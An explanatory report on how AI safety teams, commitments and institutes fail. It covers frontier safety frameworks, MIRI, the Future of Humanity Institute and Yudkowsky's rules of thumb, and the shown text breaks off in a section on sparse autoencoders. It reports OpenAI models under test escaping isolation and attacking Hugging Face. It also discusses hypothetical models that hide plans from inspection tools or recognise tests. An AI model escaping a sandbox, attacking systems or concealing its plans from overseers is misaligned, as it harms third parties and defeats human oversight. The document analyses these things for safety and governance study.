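# How AI safety efforts fail in organisations, and what that suggests about responses to advanced AI

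## What counts as a failure of an AI safety effort?

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its main subject today is general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and code, answer questions in most fields and, when set up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three groups. People may misuse the systems, for example to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The systems may malfunction, and in the worst case operate outside anyone's control. Wide adoption may also harm society without any misuse or malfunction, for example by disrupting the labour market.

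Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern model on examples and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The reward may poorly measure what they want, or the model may learn a goal that fits the training examples but departs from the intended one in new situations. Alignment is also not enough for safety, since a model that helps a criminal is doing what its user intends. Safety work therefore includes testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use them, and protecting model files from theft.

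In this report, a "safety effort" is any team, research programme, board, written commitment or law that a company, research institute or government has set up for AI safety. Many have ended early, lost influence or fallen short of what their founders promised, and people in the field have drawn general lessons from that record. Whether those lessons are sound depends first on what counts as a failure.

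### Who does the work

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the hands-on safety work happens inside them. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), this is because people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies that build them. The companies' safety staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, and "red-team" models by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses.

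Non-profit institutes work on a much smaller scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had received $4.38 million that year from a single funder, Open Philanthropy, according to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Other non-profits examine the companies' models from outside. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). Governments also have institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

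Outsiders depend on the companies for access, and the companies have promised them little independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that none committed to letting external evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression.

### Promises and frameworks

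A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. In 2023, the White House got 15 companies to agree to eight such promises, on matters such as red-teaming and security, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company faces no penalty for breaking such a promise, and that often nobody is responsible for checking whether it was kept. A company may even gain a reputation for responsibility from the announcement while changing nothing.

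At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers made a second set of promises, which others signed later. They agreed to publish what most people now call frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the levels of dangerous capability it will watch for and the safeguards it commits to at each level. These commitments are "if-then". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, limit access and monitor use in real time. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

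The distinction between voluntary and binding commitments is becoming less clear. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

### Five kinds of failure

A research programme can fail to achieve its goal. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that did not rely on the training methods behind modern models, hoping that the resulting systems would be easier to align. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, still had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work.

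A company can dissolve a safety team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in May 2024 when the team's lead, Jan Leike, resigned. It can also keep a team but stop listening to it. Outsiders have more trouble seeing this, because the team loses its power to delay or change a release but keeps its name, staff and publications.

An AI safety effort also fails when a board, committee or advisory group that is meant to restrain a company cannot do so. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could fail in this way. The group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do, but Stelling and colleagues observe that OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership make decisions without it. A committee of OpenAI's board may reverse those decisions. The arrangement would fail if the leadership bypassed the group on a dangerous release and the committee did not intervene.

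Missed promises are easier to document, at least when the promise was specific. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework. A company can also avoid technically breaking a promise by rewriting it before it has to be kept.

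The last kind of failure is a warning that nobody acts on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an example. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the open internet from a supposedly isolated environment. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation that ended in July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an attack may count as a "warning shot", the field's term for an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger is real. Most warnings are smaller, such as a strange log entry or a memo from a worried engineer.

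### Comparing the aim with the outcome

An AI safety effort should be judged against the aim that the people responsible stated at the start, not by whether its results disappoint. If it fell short, the next question is whether the organisation's conduct explains the gap or the problem was simply too hard. This distinction matters for prediction because an organisation that ignores warnings about one model may well ignore them about the next, while a competent, well-run team's failure on one problem is little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

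When a promise is vague, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken it. One of the eight White House commitments, for example, has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues dealt with the vagueness by turning the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for proof. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

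A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public proof that a company had kept a promise, and for most of the eight promises the companies had never agreed to publish any. That average therefore doesn't show that companies broke about half their promises. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those firms largely do not develop models, and others may have had a security reason for not disclosing their defences. The low score is strong evidence of poor disclosure but much weaker evidence of poor security.

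The second step is harder still, as MIRI's case shows. Soares listed three possible reasons for the failure: his team had done the work badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He led the research and did not know which was right, so outsiders should be cautious about claiming to know how much of the failure was due to the organisation and how much to the problem.

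Comparing companies with their peers helps a little, because difficulty alone is a poor excuse for not doing something another company has managed. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

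| Part of the framework | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap on governance is 55 percentage points. Risk committees and internal auditors have long been used in banking and nuclear power, and some AI companies have committed to versions of them. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that this may be an "adoption problem", meaning that the practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. Even the best commitments combined reach only 39% on risk analysis. That looks more like an "innovation problem", where there may not yet be a mature method to adopt. Under the test, weak governance is evidence of a problem in the organisation, while weak risk analysis is evidence that the work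 is difficult.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five they count as leading in capabilities. A firm further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what it writes, and so be freer to write more. A high top score therefore shows that some company was willing to make the promise, but not that any company has kept it under commercial pressure.

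### When a change of plan is not a failure

Safety policies for a fast-moving technology have to change, so a revision is not necessarily a retreat. The wording of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, however, did become looser between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and drops the number. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in governance, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores because of these changes.

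This is a loss for anyone trying to hold Google DeepMind to its word, but it does not establish that the company became less careful. Its staff may have found that they could not usefully measure a doubling, in which case removing the figure was an honest correction. A company can also tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. The same revision can weaken a policy in one place and strengthen it in another. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers used their 2025 updates to add risks that earlier versions had left out, such as harmful manipulation. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is true. Anthropic did publish its reasons at length when it removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its own policy. That does not show the reasons were good, but it lets other people dispute them.

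Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing a company that is learning from one whose standards are drifting by looking at when it makes revisions. Learning should produce revisions that follow new information about safety, while drift should produce revisions that follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. The test needs a long run of revisions, because frontier companies release models so often that almost any single change will fall close to both new safety information and a competitive event.

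Reorganisations should be judged with the same care. When MIRI wound down its 2017 programme, some researchers left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new projects. The programme had failed to achieve its aim, but stopping it was probably good management, because MIRI's leaders believed that the field was working to a deadline and that slow work was not worth continuing. When a company dissolves a safety team, assessors need to find out what happened to the team's people, computing power and say over releases.

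### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all the evidence on these questions consists of case histories, and much of it comes from departing staff, journalists or the companies themselves. Each of these sources has a weakness. Former employees such as Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI, saw things that no outsider could, and Saunders gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. But people who resign in protest are the ones who disagreed most, and contented colleagues have less reason to speak. Journalists often depend on the same insiders. The companies have the fullest records, but they choose what to release.

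Some company evidence deserves more trust because it embarrasses the company, which has little reason to invent it. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission, in its own technical report, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A deeper problem is the selection effect: some cases are more likely than others to be noticed and recorded. Disasters attract investigators, but a safety team that quietly persuades its managers to delay a release for a month may leave no public trace. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they are clear that such cases show how organisations drift towards failure, not how often they do. Failures can also go unrecorded, since a company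 that ignores a warning and gets lucky has no reason to tell anyone. Nobody has a full list of safety efforts from which to work out a failure rate.

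## Which rules of thumb are used to predict failure, and do they hold up?

People in the field have no failure rate, so they predict failure with rules of thumb. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI wrote most of the well-known ones around 2017, before any company had published a frontier safety framework. They took lessons from a psychology experiment, computer security, and the early history of flight and nuclear power, and applied them to AI projects that mostly did not exist yet. A rule that holds in its original field may therefore be wrong about AI companies.

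### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017 many researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was decades away. Some concluded that safety work could wait for clearer signs. Yudkowsky replied that no sign would ever be clear enough. His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

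Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care. When students were tested in groups of three, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough.

The usual explanation is "pluralistic ignorance". Each person suspects that something is wrong but tries to look calm, and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that there is no danger. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that the others have heard it too.

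Yudkowsky expected AI to produce warning signs but no clear alarm, because experts can always dispute what an advance means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers saw that AI had progressed, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had assumed. Sceptics can argue that any later milestone was also easier than it had seemed.

Yudkowsky added that even insiders often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People remember spectacularly wrong forecasts, so these examples are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that others had said "fifty years" and been right. He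 argued that forecasters feel the same in both cases. They don't see how to do the thing, and they can infer little from that about when someone else will.

Yudkowsky's evidence from surveys is weaker. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. Researchers asked about "all occupations" gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about "every task" gave a 50% chance within 44. Yudkowsky thought the gap arose because people said what sounded respectable. But the "occupations" group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated especially late, which may have pushed their final answer later. The gap shows that the forecasts were fragile, but it doesn't establish the cause.

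Yudkowsky wrongly expected that AI would seem intelligent in conversation only once AGI had arrived. Many people now find ChatGPT intelligent in conversation but do not agree that it is AGI. His mistake also supports his broader claim, because a sign he expected to be decisive appeared without settling the argument.

The best objection is that most people have practised responding to fire alarms since childhood, so they may obey them because of training as much as common knowledge. If so, an organisation could choose a signal in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train itself to act on it. Frontier safety frameworks are an attempt to do this. If a company has already named the test result that triggers a safeguard, it does not have to argue about whether the danger is real when that result appears. But the threshold must stay fixed, and Google DeepMind's removal of its numerical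 example shows how easily one can be loosened. A company's framework also gives its staff no assurance that rivals will stop too.

### The Law of Continued Failure

Yudkowsky had a second argument against waiting for an alarm. He described a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank accounts and credit applications, which is roughly how the United States has used Social Security numbers. He argued that such a country would not fix the system after a breach exposed a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to respond well would not have set up the system that way. His general rule, the Law of Continued Failure, is that an institution that fails badly and obviously will not start acting well at the next prompt.

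Yudkowsky accepted an exception to the law, which is that an institution can correct itself if it already does most of the important things right and fails at only one or two steps. Applying the law therefore requires judging how bad the original failure was, and people tend to judge this after they know what happened next.

Part of his evidence was that people who had given to MIRI last year were likely to give again, while those who had planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. This is a good example of procrastination persisting, but it is weaker evidence about disasters, because nothing had happened in between to change the donors' minds.

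Covid-19 is a closer comparison to an AI disaster. In 2021 Yudkowsky pointed out that the pandemic had killed 600,000 Americans and that US institutions had changed very little in response. He doubted that an AI disaster would do better, and suggested that government agencies might use one to win power and larger budgets, as he thought they had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But those attacks changed institutions a great deal, so Yudkowsky can fit them under the law only by saying that the changes were the wrong ones. A critic can say that about almost any reform, so the law predicts little unless someone specifies beforehand what a good response would be.

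The Law of Continued Failure also fits awkwardly with the smoke experiment. Most students got up when they were alone, so those who stayed seated in company did so because of the people around them, not because they were incompetent. If AI researchers keep quiet for the same reason, a public statement by a few respected colleagues could change their behaviour quickly, and the law would be too pessimistic. Yudkowsky's wording leaves room for this, because he predicted that the same system with the same incentives would keep producing bad results. The results after a disaster would then depend on whether it changes the incentives, which the law can't be used to predict.

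### Security mindset

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" for the habit of looking at a system and seeing how it could fail. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue, distinguishes this from the more common skill of ordinary paranoia, which is imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. Someone with security mindset asks for the argument that the system is safe, finds the assumptions in it and tries to remove as many as possible.

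In the main example, a programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the password file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a login attempt against but cannot unscramble. Safety then no longer depends on assuming that nobody can read the file.

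Removing assumptions matters because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10^2400 forms. Suppose 10^100 of them make a program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one directly.

MIRI extended security mindset to AI, arguing that danger doesn't require a human enemy because an AI system that searches hard for ways to achieve a goal may also find states its designers never considered. For example, a developer might wonder whether a system could improve itself dangerously fast overnight. An ordinary response is to estimate how likely that is. A developer with security mindset would instead make the system stop and wait for approval after a set amount of improvement, so that safety doesn't depend on the estimate.

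A second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies this to organisations. Its example is a start-up that builds trading drones and plans to think about security after it has a working prototype. The philanthropist suggests appointing a safety adviser. The security expert replies that an adviser has to win an argument every time and will run out of goodwill. She thinks a project building something new and dangerous needs a founder with security mindset. Leaders who lack the skill will also struggle to hire for it, because they cannot tell a real expert from a confident impostor.

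The dialogue also roughly estimates that a careful project will take at least 50% longer than a careless one with the same people and tools, or two years longer if that is less. A careful team therefore needs a lead over its rivals or some other large advantage.

Critics question whether lessons from computer security carry over to AI. *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, by an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, disputes the premise that security intuitions are a good guide to which alignment research will work. A hacker wants to break the system from the start, whereas an AI system's aims come from its training, and whether it will work against its developers is in dispute. MIRI answers that any powerful search is dangerous, but this helps only if the search has a harmful aim or one that doesn't take harm into account.

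Another complaint is that security experts remember breaches and forget successes. A badly designed system that nobody attacks doesn't make the news the way a stolen database does. The second dialogue itself accepts that many companies are right to release insecure software and fix it later, because nothing important depends on it. The large number of insecure products is therefore weak evidence that developers cannot do better, since many had no good reason to try. For AI, the useful comparison is with products whose makers knew a failure would be disastrous.

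### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky and his colleagues often give a project's chance of success as odds instead of a percentage. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999 and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1.

Suppose better management doubles each project's odds of success. The first project's odds become 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%, and the second's become 2 to 1, or about 67%. The same improvement adds about 0.1 percentage points to the first project's probability of success and about 17 to the second's.

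| Chance before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 15% | 26% | 11 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

A project's probability of success, plotted against the logarithm of its odds, follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Doubling the odds always moves the project the same distance along the horizontal axis, but it raises the probability much less near the ends than in the middle. In MIRI's dialogue, the drone company starts with odds of a million to one against. Polite advice improves them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. The security expert offers this as one way to understand the Law of Continued Failure.

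The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that helping a weak project is pointless. Doubling the odds of success ten times raises a project's chance from 0.1% to just over 50%, so small improvements matter a great deal if there are enough of them and each builds on the last. Even one small improvement can be worthwhile. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, raising the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation.

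The pessimism comes from the starting odds, which the curve does not determine. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, challenged those odds in his 2023 essay "Success without dignity". In Yudkowsky's circle, a failure is "undignified" if basic competence would have prevented it. Karnofsky argued that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field grew no larger and made no surprising discoveries. He thought humanity was somewhere on the steep part of the curve, where extra effort helps most, so he did not see this as a reason to relax.

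Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky's record of past predictions is a reason to put less weight on his estimates. Around the age of 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build transformative AI within about a decade. In 2008 he argued that one project could leap ahead suddenly without much computing power, which is not how modern AI developed. Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the last point, saying that modern methods progressed earlier and faster than his view had implied.

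Garfinkel's objection is about how far to defer to a forecaster, so it doesn't affect the reasoning behind each rule. It matters most where a rule depends on a guessed number. Yudkowsky was also right early on about something important, since he warned about advanced AI long before most researchers took it seriously.

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said technical problems worried him more than social ones, so his pessimism does not depend mainly on bad management. He thought that even much better cooperation would fail, because a few well-run projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI within months or a couple of years. Whether or not people accept his rules about institutions, they could be more hopeful than he is because alignment may prove easier, or still think the problem too hard.

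### Six things a project needs

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) set out what an organisation would need in order to build AGI safely. He wrote it in 2017, but MIRI held it back for years because its staff could not produce a revision they liked, and eventually published the draft almost unedited.

| Dimension | What it asks of a project |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Reliable people have both legal and practical control |
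| Research closure | The project can keep dangerous findings to those who need them |
| Strong operational security | Outsiders, including foreign intelligence agencies, cannot steal the code |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff credibly aim to benefit everyone |
| Alignment mindset | Someone with security mindset has real technical authority, and the whole team expects alignment to be hard and dangerous |
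| Requisite resources | The project can keep up with the leading developers |

In 2017 MIRI said it knew of no project that met all its conditions, though it could see ways for one to meet them. It also wanted such a project to have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety.

The list is more useful than a general warning because an assessor can look for each item separately. For instance, a company may have excellent security but untrustworthy leaders, in which case its security would not protect its models from the people most likely to misuse them.

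Some of the requirements conflict. A project that keeps its research secret gives outsiders less evidence about whether its leaders are trustworthy. External evaluators already depend on the companies for access, and a company could use security as a reason to give them less. The need for resources also pushes a project towards investors and customers, who may want faster releases than an alignment-minded team would choose. Yudkowsky described what success would require but did not show that any organisation could meet all six requirements at once.

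### Failing earlier and more embarrassingly

The earlier-failure heuristic is the expectation that a project will fail in a more embarrassing way before it reaches the sophisticated failures that discussions of AI risk often concern, such as a model that behaves perfectly in every test because it detects that it is being tested.

In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, Soares gave a list from July 2017 of 17 kinds of technical trouble that might force a leading AI developer to stop and rebuild its system. For example, the developer might want an alarm that goes off when the system has a certain kind of thought, but find that nobody can read its thoughts. Or the developer might forbid the system to reason about geopolitics, then discover that an unrelated part has been relying on that reasoning to manage a crucial internal resource.

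When Soares later published the list, he worried that it made the problem look too refined. "The real issue is earlier and more embarrassing", he wrote. He expected developers to have a huge model that they barely understood and a few crude tools for looking inside it. The tools might show that the model was planning to kill everyone, and the developers would not know how to fix it. If they trained the model until the tools stopped detecting such plans, the model might only learn to plan in ways the tools could not detect.

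Yudkowsky calls this expectation the Law of Earlier Failure, or the Law of Undignified Failure. In 2021 he explained it using Covid-19 testing. A forecaster who knew about advances in biology might have imagined new technology producing accurate tests almost immediately, but a better forecaster would have asked what would happen if US health agencies stopped hospitals from testing. He applied the same reasoning to an AI that plots openly and then stops. Competent developers would suspect that it had learned to hide its plans, but he expected real developers to be relieved and carry on.

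The heuristic is useful because it directs attention to basic precautions that people neglect as too simple. The most embarrassing AI catastrophe would be a terrorist getting help from a model that its developer failed to restrict. The next would be a model imitating an angry person and doing serious damage, after people had laughed off many smaller incidents. It would be less embarrassing if people slowly handed over control to systems they could no longer check, because that is harder to prevent. The most embarrassing failures may not be the most likely, since companies have strong reasons to prevent them and understand them best.

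The early history of steam power suggests that even an easy version of the alignment problem might not be solved at the first attempt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said the field should be able to manage alignment if it requires only removing easily detected bad behaviour. He put that case at the easy end of a difficulty scale on which building the steam engine is one of the lower marks. Engineers did not get steam engines right at first. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up trying to improve it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle and reportedly drove it into a wall. It had no brakes, which earlier steam machines had never needed.

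Cugnot survived his mistake, but if developers had to get a superintelligent AI right at the first attempt, even a problem only as hard as the steam engine could be fatal. Methods that worked on one model might fail on a much more capable successor because of flaws that a few months of repairs would have fixed. A company might also know how to make its system safe but skip the work because a rival was close behind.

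This argument assumes that the first serious mistake will also be the last, and steam engines offer no evidence for that. So far AI developers have been able to repair their mistakes, as OpenAI could after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. People disagree about how long that will remain true. If capabilities rise gradually, developers may see milder versions of each problem first. But if capabilities jump, or if a model can hide its faults, developers may learn less from practising on weaker models than they think.

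MIRI proposes that AI developers adopt engineering standards closer to NASA's than to those of ordinary machine learning. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist who worked at a firm that built missile guidance systems, partly supports this view. The physicist blames OpenAI and its rivals for not meeting such standards. He also thinks some safety researchers are wasting their time trying to write detailed specifications for AGI like those engineers use for guidance systems.

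### Which rules could turn out to be wrong?

The claims about security mindset are the easiest to check. If careful AI projects regularly finished as quickly as careless ones with similar staff and computing power, MIRI's estimate of how much safety work slows a project would be wrong. If advisers without formal power often delayed dangerous releases, its low opinion of such advisers would be wrong too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one possible test case, since the company's leadership can act without it. The predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, but both tests need information that companies rarely publish.

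Yudkowsky's fire-alarm claim could also be proved wrong if most AI researchers and governments came to agree that AGI was a few years away, and began to act on that belief, before anyone had built it. But he originally argued that if the public did panic, it would be by coincidence and because of bad reasoning, so a defender could dismiss a widespread change of opinion even if it turned out to be right. A defender could also appeal to the definition of AGI, because people who disagree about whether it has arrived will also disagree about whether the warning came first.

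A fair test of the Law of Continued Failure would specify, before the next disaster, which institutions are failing badly, what a competent response would include, and how long they have to make it. Otherwise, the law's defenders can dismiss every reform as too little and call any institution that improves one of the exceptions.

The logistic curve can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the starting odds. If those odds are a million to one against success, nobody could detect even a large error in the estimate from a single project, because failure is the expected result either way. Assessors can already score a project on Yudkowsky's six dimensions, but nobody can yet show that a higher score leads to safer AGI.

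The earlier-failure heuristic is the most likely to fit any outcome. Almost every failure is simpler than some other failure that people have discussed, so someone can always call it early and embarrassing afterwards. Yudkowsky has even said that he expects developers to fail in ways undignified enough to surprise him. The July 2026 attack seems to fit the heuristic, since OpenAI's staff had seen models get out of a supposedly isolated environment weeks earlier. But a fair test would have required forecasters to rank the likely failures before the evaluation began. They could still do this for the next generation of models, and the heuristic would lose support if developers handled the simple problems well but failed on a subtle one.

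## How have alignment research programmes and institutes fallen short?

Some alignment research programmes and institutes have already ended or changed course, so their histories can be compared with these rules of thumb. In some cases the organisation worked badly, and in others it worked well but the idea was wrong.

### MIRI's turn from research to policy

Before 2017 MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI announced that it would continue this work and also start new research. Researchers on the new programme looked for different basic methods for computers to search for good solutions, and for kinds of machine reasoning that people could follow. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares announced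 that the new programme had largely failed.

MIRI kept most of this work private by default. Outsiders therefore knew the project had failed but lacked the evidence to investigate why, a question Soares had left open. MIRI was following its own advice, since Yudkowsky's list of six requirements includes sharing dangerous findings only with people who need them. But other researchers can learn little from a failure kept private, and another group could try the same ideas and fail in the same way.

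MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) described public communication and policy change as its top priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a long period. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

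MIRI's turn to policy rests mostly on its leaders' wider view of how hard alignment is, which many researchers dispute. In 2020 they were already pessimistic about most of the methods that other researchers were using. The failure of MIRI's own programme does not fully explain the change, because one unusual project is weak evidence about those methods. Lack of money does not explain it either, since MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for about two years.

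### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford produced influential research, but its relationship with the university broke down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with three years of funding, to study the largest questions about humanity's future. He tried to protect his researchers from teaching and pressure to publish conventional papers. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience, and FHI was one of the first places to employ people to work on AI safety and governance. At its peak it had about 40 staff.

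*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's account of the institute (FHI) and its closure. Anders Sandberg had worked there since 2006, and he warns that his account is not unbiased. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI never spent much of it, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and in 2020 froze both hiring and fundraising. FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them, so it had to recruit constantly, and the freeze shrank it quickly. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

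Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. But Sandberg also says that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the faculty, seriously misjudged several messages to the rest of the university, and did not adapt its informal structure well as it grew.

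Former staff gave Ough a similar account for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The university had reprimanded FHI for minor offences such as using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford.

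In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email that contained a racist claim and a slur. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom told Ough that the university denied any link between the email and FHI's closure, and said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the conflict. Oxford has said little else, so most of the evidence comes from FHI's side.

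Disagreement over what counted as good work seems to have worsened FHI's relationship with the faculty. A former assistant director said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic centre in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. FHI's own AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It did well as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is good evidence that the host institution was holding the work back. Other FHI staff also considered leaving but valued the Oxford name. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

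### Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders

A research method can fail in an organisation that is working well. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models produce their answers, published disappointing results for a tool it had invested in heavily.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers but struggle to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network with a large dictionary of "latents", trained to rebuild the activations using only a few latents at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one recognisable concept, such as danger or profanity, so that they could see which concepts a model was using.

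Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a real model to check the latents against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried the tool on a "downstream" task, meaning one with practical value outside interpretability research. They used it to detect prompts from users with harmful aims, including prompts with added "jailbreaks", text designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful latents to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training examples.

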